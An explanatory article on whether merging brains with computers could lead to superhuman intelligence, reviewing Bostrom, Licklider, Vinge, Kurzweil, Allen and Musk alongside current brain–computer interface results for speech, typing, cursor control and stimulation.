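# Merging brains with machines as a route to superhuman intelligence

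## What would it mean to merge a brain with a machine?

To merge a brain with a machine is to create a lasting physical connection between a living brain, or living brain tissue, and computing hardware, so that the two work as one system. Some technologists expect people to reach superhuman intelligence this way, by adding computing power to their own minds. In the more usual picture, engineers build a separate mind that outthinks everyone. The idea of merging draws on medicine, where surgeons already implant electrodes that let paralysed people control a computer, and on a longer-running philosophical discussion of how an intelligence greater than ours might arise.

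### Superhuman intelligence and five paths to it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to social skills and wisdom in general. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* reworded the definition, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, gives as an intellect whose thinking is far better than that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Because both definitions cover nearly every field, a merger that gave a person only perfect recall and instant arithmetic would fall well short of superintelligence.

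The earlier paper leaves open what the intellect runs on. A digital computer would qualify, and so would a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", so nothing in the definition rules out a person joined to a machine. The book names five paths:

- artificial intelligence, meaning software that reaches the level without copying any particular brain;
- whole brain emulation, a computer copy of one brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does;
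- biological enhancement, for example many rounds of embryo selection within a single generation;
- brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both;
- networks and organisations, in which many people, well connected and well organised, become superintelligent as a group.

The last of these seems to conflict with the 1998paper, which says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". The two are consistent if the book means groups that are far better connected than any that exist.

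Only the BCI path is plainly a merger, and *SRG 4*, the guide's next instalment, reports that Bostrom thought it unlikely to produce superintelligence. Emulation is a quite different procedure, though it is often grouped with merging. Bostrom describes the steps in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians freeze a brain or vitrify it (cool it into a glass-like solid), slice it thinly, photograph the slices through microscopes, map the connections from the images, add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the combined model on a supercomputer. This leaves a program and a sliced brain, with no living tissue joined to a machine.

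### How a machine reads a brain

There is no consensus on what counts as a BCI, according to GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report to the US Congress by its audit office. The report defines a BCI as technology that lets a person control an external device with brain signals. This definition covers reading, which is recording neural activity. Other definitions also include writing, which is changing that activity, usually with electrical pulses. According to *The present and future of neural interfaces*, most systems do only one of the two.

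Reading a brain means detecting the activity of its neurons, which signal to one another in brief electrical pulses. A neuron "fires" when it sends a pulse. When a person tries to move a hand or pronounce a sound, neurons in the parts of the brain that control movement fire in a pattern that depends on the movement or sound. A sensor picks up some of this activity. A computer then runs a decoder, a program that has learned from examples which patterns go with which attempts. The decoder picks the most likely attempt and turns it into an output. For example, it may move a cursor when the person imagines moving a hand.

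*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that shows the whole chain from recording neurons to producing speech. The participant was a man in his forties whose speech strangers could no longer understand because he had ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles. Surgeons placed four small grids of electrodes 1.5 mm deep in the strip of cortex that drives the muscles of speech. The grids had 256 electrodes in all, each able to record one neuron or a few. The man then tried to say sentences that appeared on a screen, which gave the software neural activity paired with known words. Half an hour of this was enough for a 50-word vocabulary. From then on, the decoder estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he was attempting. One language model assembled the sounds into words, two more picked the most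 likely sentence, and a synthetic voice read it aloud.

The electrodes sat in motor cortex and recorded an attempt to speak, so it would be a mistake to call this mind reading. The decoder tended to confuse sounds that the mouth forms in similar ways, as one would expect if the signal is mostly an instruction to muscles. The language models also supply part of the result by favoring probable English sentences. If each electrode picked up four neurons, the implant would be recording only about a thousand of the roughly 100 billion that Bostrom's 1998 paper gives for the human brain, or one in a hundred million.

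### Where the sensor sits

The amount of information a decoder receives depends on how close the sensor is to the neurons. According to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, only electrodes inside the cortex can detect individual neurons firing. Sensors further out register the summed activity of large groups of neurons. *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* explains that the skull and skin weaken the signal recorded at the scalp and spread it sideways.

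The resolution figures below for arrays in and on the brain come from *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, and the scalp figures come from *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact*.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Resolution | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | Single neurons firing, plus local group activity | 10–100 micrometres; under 1 ms | Opening the skull; infection risk; a signal that fades as tissue reacts |
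| Array on the brain's surface | Group activity | Millimetres in space; milliseconds in time | Surgery, with less damage to tissue |
| Electrodes on a stent in a blood vessel | Group activity along about 25 mm of nearby cortex | Too coarse for single neurons | A catheter procedure; placement only where a suitable vessel runs |
| Cap on the scalp (EEG) | Weak, blurred activity of large areas | About 10 mm; about 50 ms | No surgery; daily set-up and often long training |

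*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no design yet combines fine resolution with low invasiveness. Implant surgery may be well worth the risk for a patient who cannot speak, but a healthy person who wants to think faster has much less to gain from it. GAO notes that, because of the risks of surgery, implant trials are currently limited to people with severe disabilities.

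### Why writing is harder

To write to the brain, an electrode in the cortex passes a current of a few millionths of an ampere or more, which makes neurons fire. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews imaging and modelling work and describes the responding neurons as sparse and scattered. Much of the scatter comes from axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, because the current sets off whichever fibres pass nearby. The same pulse can therefore have different effects at another electrode or in another layer of cortex. Before that work, early researchers pictured a sphere of activated tissue around the electrode's tip, with the rule I = kr², where I is the current, r the distance it reaches and k a constant. On that rule, reaching twice as far takes four times the current.

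The effects of stimulation also spread to other brain areas. In *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons*, Ruszala, Mazurek and Schieber (2023) stimulated the area that handles touch and recorded from two areas that handle movement. The pulses changed the firing of most of the recorded neurons, and suppressed more activity than they excited.

Even a simple touch is difficult to reproduce. People with electrodes in the touch area of the brain feel sensations in their own hand, sometimes as pressure and sometimes as tingling or buzzing. In *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues (2025) worked with three men who had spinal cord injuries but could still feel the base of the thumb. In each trial, a machine poked the man there, then he received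 two bursts of stimulation and said which felt more like the poke. In one burst, the current rose and fell with the depth of the poke. The other copied the way real neurons respond, with strong activity at contact and release and little in between. The copied pattern felt more like the poke for 32% of the single electrodes tested and 75% of the groups of four neighbouring electrodes used together.

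So imitation helps, but the experimenters relied on others' recordings of how the touch area responds to contact. Nobody has such a recording for a memory or a line of argument. *Interfacing with the Brain* states that writing memories or specific skills into the brain is not yet possible, and that nobody knows how the brain codes complex memories. It adds that ordinary stimulation ends when the current stops, whereas a memory needs lasting changes in the connections between neurons.

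A decoder, which reads from the brain, needs only a reliable correlation between a pattern of activity and an intention, and it can learn one from examples while the brain carries on as usual. A device that writes to the brain has to cause the right pattern in the right cells, with an instrument that also activates their neighbours. Part of this problem goes away if the brain can learn a new code, because the device then doesn't have to reproduce the brain's own. Hu and colleagues review experiments in which monkeys and rodents learned to use artificial patterns as cues, much as a person learns Morse code. The limits of this approach are how many patterns a person can tell apart and how long the learning takes.

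### Four things people call a merger

Take a woman in Lisbon who gets a letter from her landlord in Portuguese, which she cannot read.

She might photograph it with her phone and read the translation. People who depend this heavily on outside devices sometimes say, loosely, that they have already merged with them. But the phone isn't physically joined to her, and she can put it down.

With an implant that speeds up communication, she would ask for the translation by attempting to say the words, and perhaps dictate her reply the same way. If the implant is permanent, this is a merger in the strict sense, though a minimal one. The computer still translates and she still decides what to answer, so only the speed of communication between them has changed. That speed is called bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and machine, measured in bits per second.

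A deeper merger would give her added hardware or tissue that does part of the thinking. She would look at the letter and understand that the rent is going up without consulting a translation, because the added part would have done some of the work that her own language areas do for English. This requires reading from and writing to brain areas at the same time, and nobody knows the code those areas use. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a speculative proposal to connect brains to remote computers through tiny robots in the tissue, describes a merger about this deep, but acknowledges that injected facts might not bring understanding. The added part could also be alive. Hu and colleagues discuss interfaces that include brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, but for repairing injuries and helping implants settle in.

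In gradual replacement, hardware takes over the work of her brain piece by piece until little or no living tissue is left. If every new piece did exactly what the old one had done, she would still be unable to read the letter after the last neuron was replaced. Replacement by itself only preserves abilities, so any gain would have to come afterwards, from speeding up or extending the hardware. The arrangement is a merger as long as some living tissue remains, but after that she is much closer to a whole brain emulation.

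These differences matter because we can learn little about one kind from evidence about another. A fast speech implant would help the woman who wants to dictate her reply, but it would be almost no evidence that a device could understand things for her.

### Four claims, and route versus result

People who say that humans will merge with machines may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that no law of nature forbids a joined brain and computer from reaching superhuman intelligence. The second is that such a merger will happen, which also depends on money, surgery and what people want. The third is that it will happen before superhuman AI arrives, since even a merger that was certain to happen could come decades later. The fourth is that no legislation, choice or rival technology would stop it.

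The last two claims are independent of each other. A merger might come first because one group pressed ahead with something that everyone could have declined, or it might be unavoidable but come late. Both claims assume that a merger happens, and so that it is possible. But a merger could be possible without ever happening, and could happen without being first or unavoidable, so a good argument that it is possible leaves the other three claims open.

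Merging a brain with a machine is a route to superhuman intelligence if it produces the first such intelligence. If merging becomes possible only after superhuman AI exists, perhaps because that AI worked out how to build the interface, it is a result of superhuman intelligence rather than a route to it, even though the person who merges might gain enormously.

A merger is the route to superhuman intelligence only if the combined system reaches a level that its machine half could not reach by itself. Two other cases are easy to confuse with this. In the first, modest implants make AI researchers somewhat quicker, and they build a superhuman AI sooner. The implants would have sped up the AI path, but the first superhuman intelligence would still be an AI. Bostrom makes a similar argument about biological enhancement in his essay for The Conversation, where he says that smarter people would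 make faster progress in computer science and so machines would overtake them sooner. In the second case, a person and a computer pass Bostrom's test once joined, but the computer would have passed it alone.

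## Why do some people expect a merger to produce superhuman intelligence?

The case for merging rests on four arguments. The oldest, from 1960, is by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing. He thought that people and computers had opposite strengths and would do best in close partnership. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought it easier to improve a working mind than to build one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the falling price of computing, and Elon Musk argues from how slowly people type and talk. Kurzweil and Musk mean hardware in the brain. Licklider and Vinge wrote mostly about screens, networks and shared computers, so much of their evidence concerns a merger only in the loose sense.

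### Licklider's temporary partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) began from a log of his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He had spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked things up, calculated, plotted graphs, and spent further hours telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments, no two of which measured speech against noise in the same way. After several hours of converting the figures so that he could compare them, he saw the answer within a few seconds.

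He argued that most technical thinking is clerical work of this kind, which computers do faster and more accurately than people. He thought people were better at setting goals, framing hypotheses and handling the unexpected. He concluded that a person and a computer, "coupled together very tightly", would think much more effectively than the person alone.

The log gives a rough ceiling on the gain. If a computer had done the clerical 85% instantly, Licklider could have done nearly seven times as much of the remaining work in the same hours (1/0.15). That would have made him far more productive, but his insights would have been no deeper. He might also have taken on harder problems, since he admitted that clerical feasibility often decided which ones he attempted. The log covers only one man, who feared he was typical but couldn't know. The gain also doesn't depend on an implant. The things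 Licklider listed as still missing from the partnership were shared computers, bigger and better organised memories, better programming languages, and better equipment for input and output.

He also expected the partnership to end. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of the things only brains could then do, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking "to machines alone". But he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He based its length on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be 10 or 500.

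The 1980 date was much too early, and more than forty years after it people were still setting the goals for their computers. Licklider's forecast about equipment was more accurate. He expected "thinking centers", linked to one another and to individual users, within 10 or 15 years, and a small network of shared computers was running by the early 1970s. His argument gives a reason to think that a person with a computer outperforms a person without one, but he also expected the computer to overtake the pair later, so the argument supports less than modern advocates of merging want it to.

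### Vinge: starting from a working mind

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, made a bolder claim. He listed four ways in which technology might create a greater-than-human intelligence:

- a computer might reach that level;
- a large network might "wake up" together with its users;
- interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
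- biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

He grouped the network and the interface under the name intelligence amplification, which now usually means raising a person's intellectual abilities with tools, implants or biology instead of building a separate mind. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain. Anyone who builds an AI must first work out what people are and then build a machine that is all of that, whereas an amplifier only has to add to what is there. As an example of how far ordinary tools had already gone, he suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

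He also expected gains to compound, because a greater-than-human intelligence driving research would speed up progress, including progress toward still greater intelligence. So an amplifier would not have to produce a superhuman person in one step, as long as each improvement helped its users build the next. But compounding works at least as well for AI, so it gives no reason to expect an amplified person to reach superhuman intelligence before AI does.

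The weak premise is that AI builders must understand what people are. Engineers train language models on enormous amounts of text without knowing how a brain understands a sentence. The deeper kinds of merger do need something like that knowledge, and the brain's code for understanding is still unknown. Vinge's comparison therefore holds for tools outside the head, which can leave the brain alone, but looks much weaker for implants.

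Vinge recognized much of this in *Technological Singularity*, the version of the paper he published in *Whole Earth Review* later that year. A slow link into the brain seemed feasible to him, because people are good at learning and the electrodes might not have to hit precisely chosen neurons. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast pathway that the brain does not already have would be "vastly more intractable". His one suggestion was to have the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming. He proposed trying this on animals and expected no intellectual gains in the early years.

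Most of the projects he recommended involved no surgery. They included human–computer teams at chess tournaments, software that helps groups work together, and the internet, where he saw the fastest progress.

His forecast can be checked because it has dates. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Nothing that existed then was far better than people in nearly every field, so the thirty-year forecast failed, although the wider range runs until 2030.

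Of his four paths, AI had moved furthest by that date. Computer programs were passing bar exams, writing essays and turning plain English into working code. Networks had also advanced, with smartphones and social media connecting most of the world's population, but no network had become a single mind. The intimate interfaces were much further behind, with a small number of paralysed people able to move a cursor or produce words through an implant. Biologists had not improved healthy people's intelligence on anything like the same scale. This is roughly the reverse of the ranking one would expect if amplifying intelligence through the brain were the easy route.

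In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and still treated amplification as a possible route. He repeated the writer David Brin's image of computers as an extra outer layer of the brain, which supplies as much processing power as anyone wants while the living part supplies desires and goals. But he remarked that biological life "doesn't have legs". He also noted that in networks of people and machines, the human side could never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom". If most of the growth comes from the machines, it is harder to say what the living part adds to the system's intelligence, as opposed to its aims.

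### Kurzweil's exponential trends

Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of a merger in the strict sense. He set out his case in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and restated it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.
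2. The trend does not depend on any one technology. It held before the transistor existed and will continue after transistors stop shrinking.
3. Biologists are coming to understand the body better, and engineers are learning to build at ever smaller scales.
4. Engineers will therefore be able to connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most reasoning and language, to layers of simulated neurons in the cloud.
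5. People who use the connection will have millions of times the computing power that biology gave them, and their intelligence will expand with it.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. Kurzweil calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing the new book as it did in 2005. That amounts to doubling about every 16 months for roughly 18 years. His graph of computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023 is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth rate was roughly constant. In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that people underestimate this kind of growth because they assume future gains will be only as large as recent ones. He predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he wrote the essay.

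The third step needs different evidence, because a graph of computing per dollar does not measure how many neurons a device can reach or how well anyone understands what those neurons are doing. The fifth step is also a leap, since access to a million times more computing power does not automatically make a person a million times more intelligent.

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, though skills such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay may take a few years longer. In a TED talk reported by NAB Amplify, he said that nanobots would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s and expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him describing the nanobots as molecule-sized robots that would enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. On the radio programme Science Friday, he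 stood by both 2029 and 2045 and said that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter.

In this sequence, superhuman AI comes before the merger. The jacket of the 2024 book puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s and direct connection to the brain by 2045. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil as saying that "aided by superhuman AI, we will engineer" the interfaces. The most prominent advocate of merging therefore forecasts a merger as a result of superhuman intelligence rather than a route to it. The TED talk puts the first links in the 2030s, so the two might overlap, but the AI still helps to build the interface.

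Kurzweil might reply that it hardly matters whether AI becomes superhuman before people can merge with it. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he writes that "the AIs will become part of us", so whatever they do, we will be doing. That may comfort people who worry about being left behind, but if AI became superhuman first, people would still have to live alongside it until the interface was ready.

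The main dates are still ahead, but the 2030s are little more than three years away, and the hardware is at an early stage. On 2 September 2026, a Californian company called Subsense announced that Kurzweil was joining it as a product and vision advisor. Oreskovic (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company wants to get charged nanoparticles into the brain by having people inhale them through the nose, like an allergy spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would control the particles so that they stimulated neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and is doing pre-clinical work, including some experiments on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

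This is a first attempt at the mechanism Kurzweil has in mind, though the particles depend on the cap and are not robots. Subsense plans medical uses first and a consumer product later. To meet Kurzweil's timetable, it or a competitor would have to progress from work in mice to a working link between the human neocortex and the cloud by the end of the 2030s. Kurzweil also now has a professional interest in the forecast, which is a reason to give more weight to the trial results than to his confidence.

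### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the standard objection to Kurzweil's extrapolation in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *Technology Review* in 2011. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length.

Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware would get faster but argued that superhuman intelligence also needs much smarter software. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, breaks the argument into premises. Programmers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, largely because of what he called the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists learn about the brain,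 the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Each advance therefore takes more effort, even as the tools improve. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the pair's comparison with a bird, in which a complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.

Allen also said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that single research projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is not, just as nobody can predict the path of one gas particle but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from what they know about its particles, and nobody has a comparable derivation for the output of laboratories, which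 share funders, fashions and bottlenecks. Kurzweil's better answer is that when a particular technology such as the vacuum tube nears its limits, researchers put their effort into a successor. Computing has kept to its growth curve through several such changes.

Kurzweil argued that the brain must consist largely of repeated parts, because it has around 100 trillion connections but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information about its design. In his view, these parts include about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex, and scientists could understand the brain by working out the parts and how they connect. This is a fair answer to the claim that every circuit is unique. However, a short design can still be very hard to understand, just as a compact computer program written by somebody else can be hard to follow.

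Kurzweil grants in the same passage that experience and learning add significantly to the information in a brain, which creates a further problem for merging. He points out that AI systems can learn too, so an engineer building a new mind can work from the general plan and let the machine learn the rest. But adding to a particular person's mind requires connecting to what that person has already learned, and none of that is in the genome. The person might learn the device's code instead, but we can't tell from the size of the genome how much of it they could learn.

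AI Impacts judged that Allen's argument could not decide the date, because he offered no measure of how fast brain science or AI was moving or how far either had to go, and people with at least as much expertise disagreed with him. Allen thought that AI research was far from building an equivalent of the brain from scratch and unlikely to improve quickly, but it has since improved very quickly. Kurzweil had observed in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions, which is still true. The complexity brake was an argument about understanding, and AI developers have made progress without much of it, but people who want to write thoughts into a living brain have found no way to do the same. So Kurzweil can be right about AI while Allen is right about the brain, in which case the AI would arrive without the merger.

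### Musk and the slow link

Musk's argument, which he has made in talks and interviews for about a decade, depends less on neuroscience. He argues that a person and their phone already work as one system, with abilities no unaided human ever had, such as finding almost any published fact in seconds. In his view, information passes between the two too slowly, especially on the way out of the brain, because people can take in a screenful at a glance but can reply only with their thumbs or voice. The slowest link limits the whole system, so a direct connection with much higher bandwidth would make the combined system far more intelligent, perhaps enough to keep pace with AI.

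Others have held parts of this view. In 1960, Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" but added that their nervous systems have very many channels active at once. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, Kurzweil called devices that carry facts for us "brain extenders" and said they count as part of who we are. At the Subsense event, he described the smartphone as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI.

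If a person with a phone already counts as one system, as in the loose sense of merger, then most of the gain has happened without surgery. An implant's extra speed would help someone who knows exactly what he wants to say and is slowed by typing, but not someone who is still working out what he thinks. In Licklider's log, slow output might explain only the hours he spent telling an assistant how to plot graphs. The searching, calculating and plotting took long because he did them by hand, and a computer with an ordinary keyboard now does most of that work in moments.

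Vinge's figure of a million bits per second also does little to support Musk's argument, because it was for signals going into the brain through the visual system, while Musk complains mainly about the brain's output.

Musk also recommends the link as protection against AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that nobody can stop people from merging with machines. Either claim could be true even if merging never made anyone superhumanly intelligent.

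In June 2026 Musk reportedly went beyond the argument about speed and said that Neuralink, his implant company, could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) found that at least one of the quotations circulating online had no confirmed source. The examples in the reported remarks were speech for people who cannot talk, sight for people who have lost their eyes or optic nerves, and walking for people who are paralysed. These would be major medical advances, but they would give patients abilities that most people already have. Neuralink's trials have so far shown that paralysed patients can control digital devices with neural signals alone. This is evidence that an implant can replace a lost output, but not that a faster output would help a healthy person think better.

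## What can brain–computer interfaces do now, and how fast are they improving?

By late 2026, an implant could let a paralysed person talk through a computer at nearly half the speed of ordinary conversation, or move a cursor about as well as other people do with a mouse. Both depend on reading signals from brain areas that control movement. Sending information into the brain is at a much earlier stage, and nobody running an implant trial has reported that a device improved a healthy person's reasoning.

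### From spelling to speaking

*Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022) describes an early speech decoder. A participant with severe paralysis spelled out sentences by silently trying to say code words for letters, such as "alpha" for "a". The system decoded 29.4 characters, or about six words, a minute from a vocabulary of 1,152 words.

The next year, Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded whole words instead of spelled-out letters as a participant with ALS tried to speak. Their system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and reached 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation, but it got 23.8% of the words wrong. In the same issue of *Nature*, Metzger and colleagues described a faster system, which reached 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, according to the review *Toward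 the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

When nearly a quarter of the words are wrong, a listener has to guess at much of what the speaker means. Card and colleagues' 256-electrode system greatly reduced the errors in 2024. According to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), it was 90.2% accurate on the second day with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and 97.5% accurate over the 8.4 months after surgery. Their participant spoke at about 32 words per minute, roughly half as fast as Willett's participant.

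*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he then used the system at home for almost two years. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (NIH, 2026) names him as Casey Harrell and reports that researchers set up the equipment for the first 280 days, then taught his caregivers to do it. He used it for more than 3,800 hours of conversations, video calls, email and texts. Of more than 180,000 sentences, he rated 79% correct or mostly correct.

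That figure is the share of sentences with no errors, while the 97.5% is the share of words that were correct. If 2.5% of words are wrong and the errors fall at random, only 78% of ten-word sentences will be entirely correct (0.975¹⁰). So the system probably works about as well at home as it did in formal tests.

In October 2026 Neuralink shared early data from its speech trial, VOICE, at an ALS conference. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) gives one participant's result as 75 words per minute with 5.8% of words wrong. The table compares the three systems that used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with figures from one person for each. The last column is speed multiplied by accuracy.

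| Result | Words per minute | Words wrong | Correct words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 47 |
| Card, 2024 | about 32 | 2.5% | 31 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 71 |

Between 2023 and 2026, the best of these rates rose by about half, because words per minute and the share of correct words each went up by a little over a fifth. The Neuralink figure is preliminary, and other participants may do worse.

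These decoders follow a person's attempt to speak, so they can't be much faster than natural speech. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute, according to *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's publications by the enthusiast site Tesla Mag. On 30 October, Musk promised that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years. That would require a signal other than attempted speech, and according to Tesla Mag, the company has published no date or number for it.

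Restoring a voice also involves more than speed. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* describes a system that turns neural activity into sound almost instantly, so its user can raise his pitch to ask a question, stress a word or sing.

### Imagined words and imagined fingers

Attempting to speak can tire someone who still has partial control of their muscles. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Meschede-Krasa and colleagues (2025) therefore asked three people with impaired speech to say sentences only in their heads. The decoder was trained on up to an hour of this inner speech and on older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14%, 24% and 33% of words wrong for the three participants. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26% to 54%.

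In slides for a hearing of the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025) lists a test in which a brain–computer interface decoded imagined speech at 146 words per minute, close to conversational speed. It got 29% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, which is too many errors for it to be much use in conversation yet.

This is closer to mind reading than anything else in the field, but the decoder still depends on words that a person deliberately forms, which appear in motor cortex as a weaker version of the activity for speaking. Willett lists decoders that work with higher-level representations of language as future work. A device would need something like that to pick up an idea before its owner had found the words.

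Typing has improved too. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two participants who typed by attempting finger movements, which software matched to letters. They calibrated the device with as few as 30 sentences. The faster of the two, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. That is 110 characters per minute, compared with 90 for an earlier device that decoded imagined handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, slightly more than the 36 that the 2025 review gives for typing on a smartphone.

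An implant that works well at first may become less reliable over time, even if its electronics still work. Impact Lab also describes a woman with ALS who received electrodes on the surface of her motor cortex in 2015. For more than three years, the device was her only means of communication. Its performance later declined, and she stopped using it at home in 2023. The researchers found no technical fault, but scans showed that her brain had shrunk, probably too much to produce reliable signals.

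### Moving a cursor

Researchers usually score cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed with accuracy. Correctly picking one of N equally likely targets conveys log₂ N bits, so picking one square from a grid of 1,024 conveys 10 bits. A person who did that once a second without mistakes would score about 10 bits per second, and wrong clicks lower the score.

In 2017, three volunteers at Stanford used brain implants to control a computer cursor at 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, had reached 4.61 by March 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* By January 2026, several participants had reached 8 to 10, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, according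 to Tesla Mag. Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026.

Software probably explains much of the latest gain. Neuralink pretrained its models on 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, without labels for what each person was trying to do, so that the models could first learn the usual patterns in the signal. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how engineers moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of its settings unchanged. The model still performed better than the second person's existing decoder. If that result holds for others, new users could benefit from recordings of people who got their implants years earlier.

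The record data rate rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in 2026, doubling about every five and a half years, but since March 2024 it has doubled about every two years. Musk suggested in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*, that the rate might reach a megabit per second in five years. Getting from 11.32 bits per second to a million takes more than 16 doublings, or about 33 years at the faster pace. To meet Musk's date, Neuralink would have to double the rate roughly every two months.

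Paradromics, a competitor, claims a much higher figure on its *Clinical Study* page, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, ten months after implantation. However, this measures how much information the implant collects, whereas a cursor score measures the choices a person makes, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Writing: touch, sight and memory

The touch experiments by Hobbs and colleagues are among the better results for writing information to the brain, but they only made a few points on the hand feel more natural. For sight, Neuralink plans a device called Blindsight. According to Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', 'Blindsight'*, a camera would capture the scene, a processor would convert it into electrical pulses, and electrodes would deliver them to the visual cortex. Each pulse should make the user see a point of light, called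 a phosphene, and thousands of these points should form a coarse picture.

Neuralink says later versions of its vision implant could exceed natural sight and add infrared, but it has not yet shown the basic version in a person. Its *Clinical Trials* page listed the human study as upcoming in September 2026, and the milestone so far was a first implant in a blind cat. More electrodes would not guarantee a sharper picture, because neighbouring points may blur together.

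Science Corporation, another American company, avoids part of this problem by putting its chip under the retina. The chip stimulates surviving cells in the eye, which pass the signal to the brain along the usual route. The chip has helped some people with macular degeneration read letters again. This is weak evidence that anyone could write to the cortex directly, because the eye and the optic nerve still do most of the encoding.

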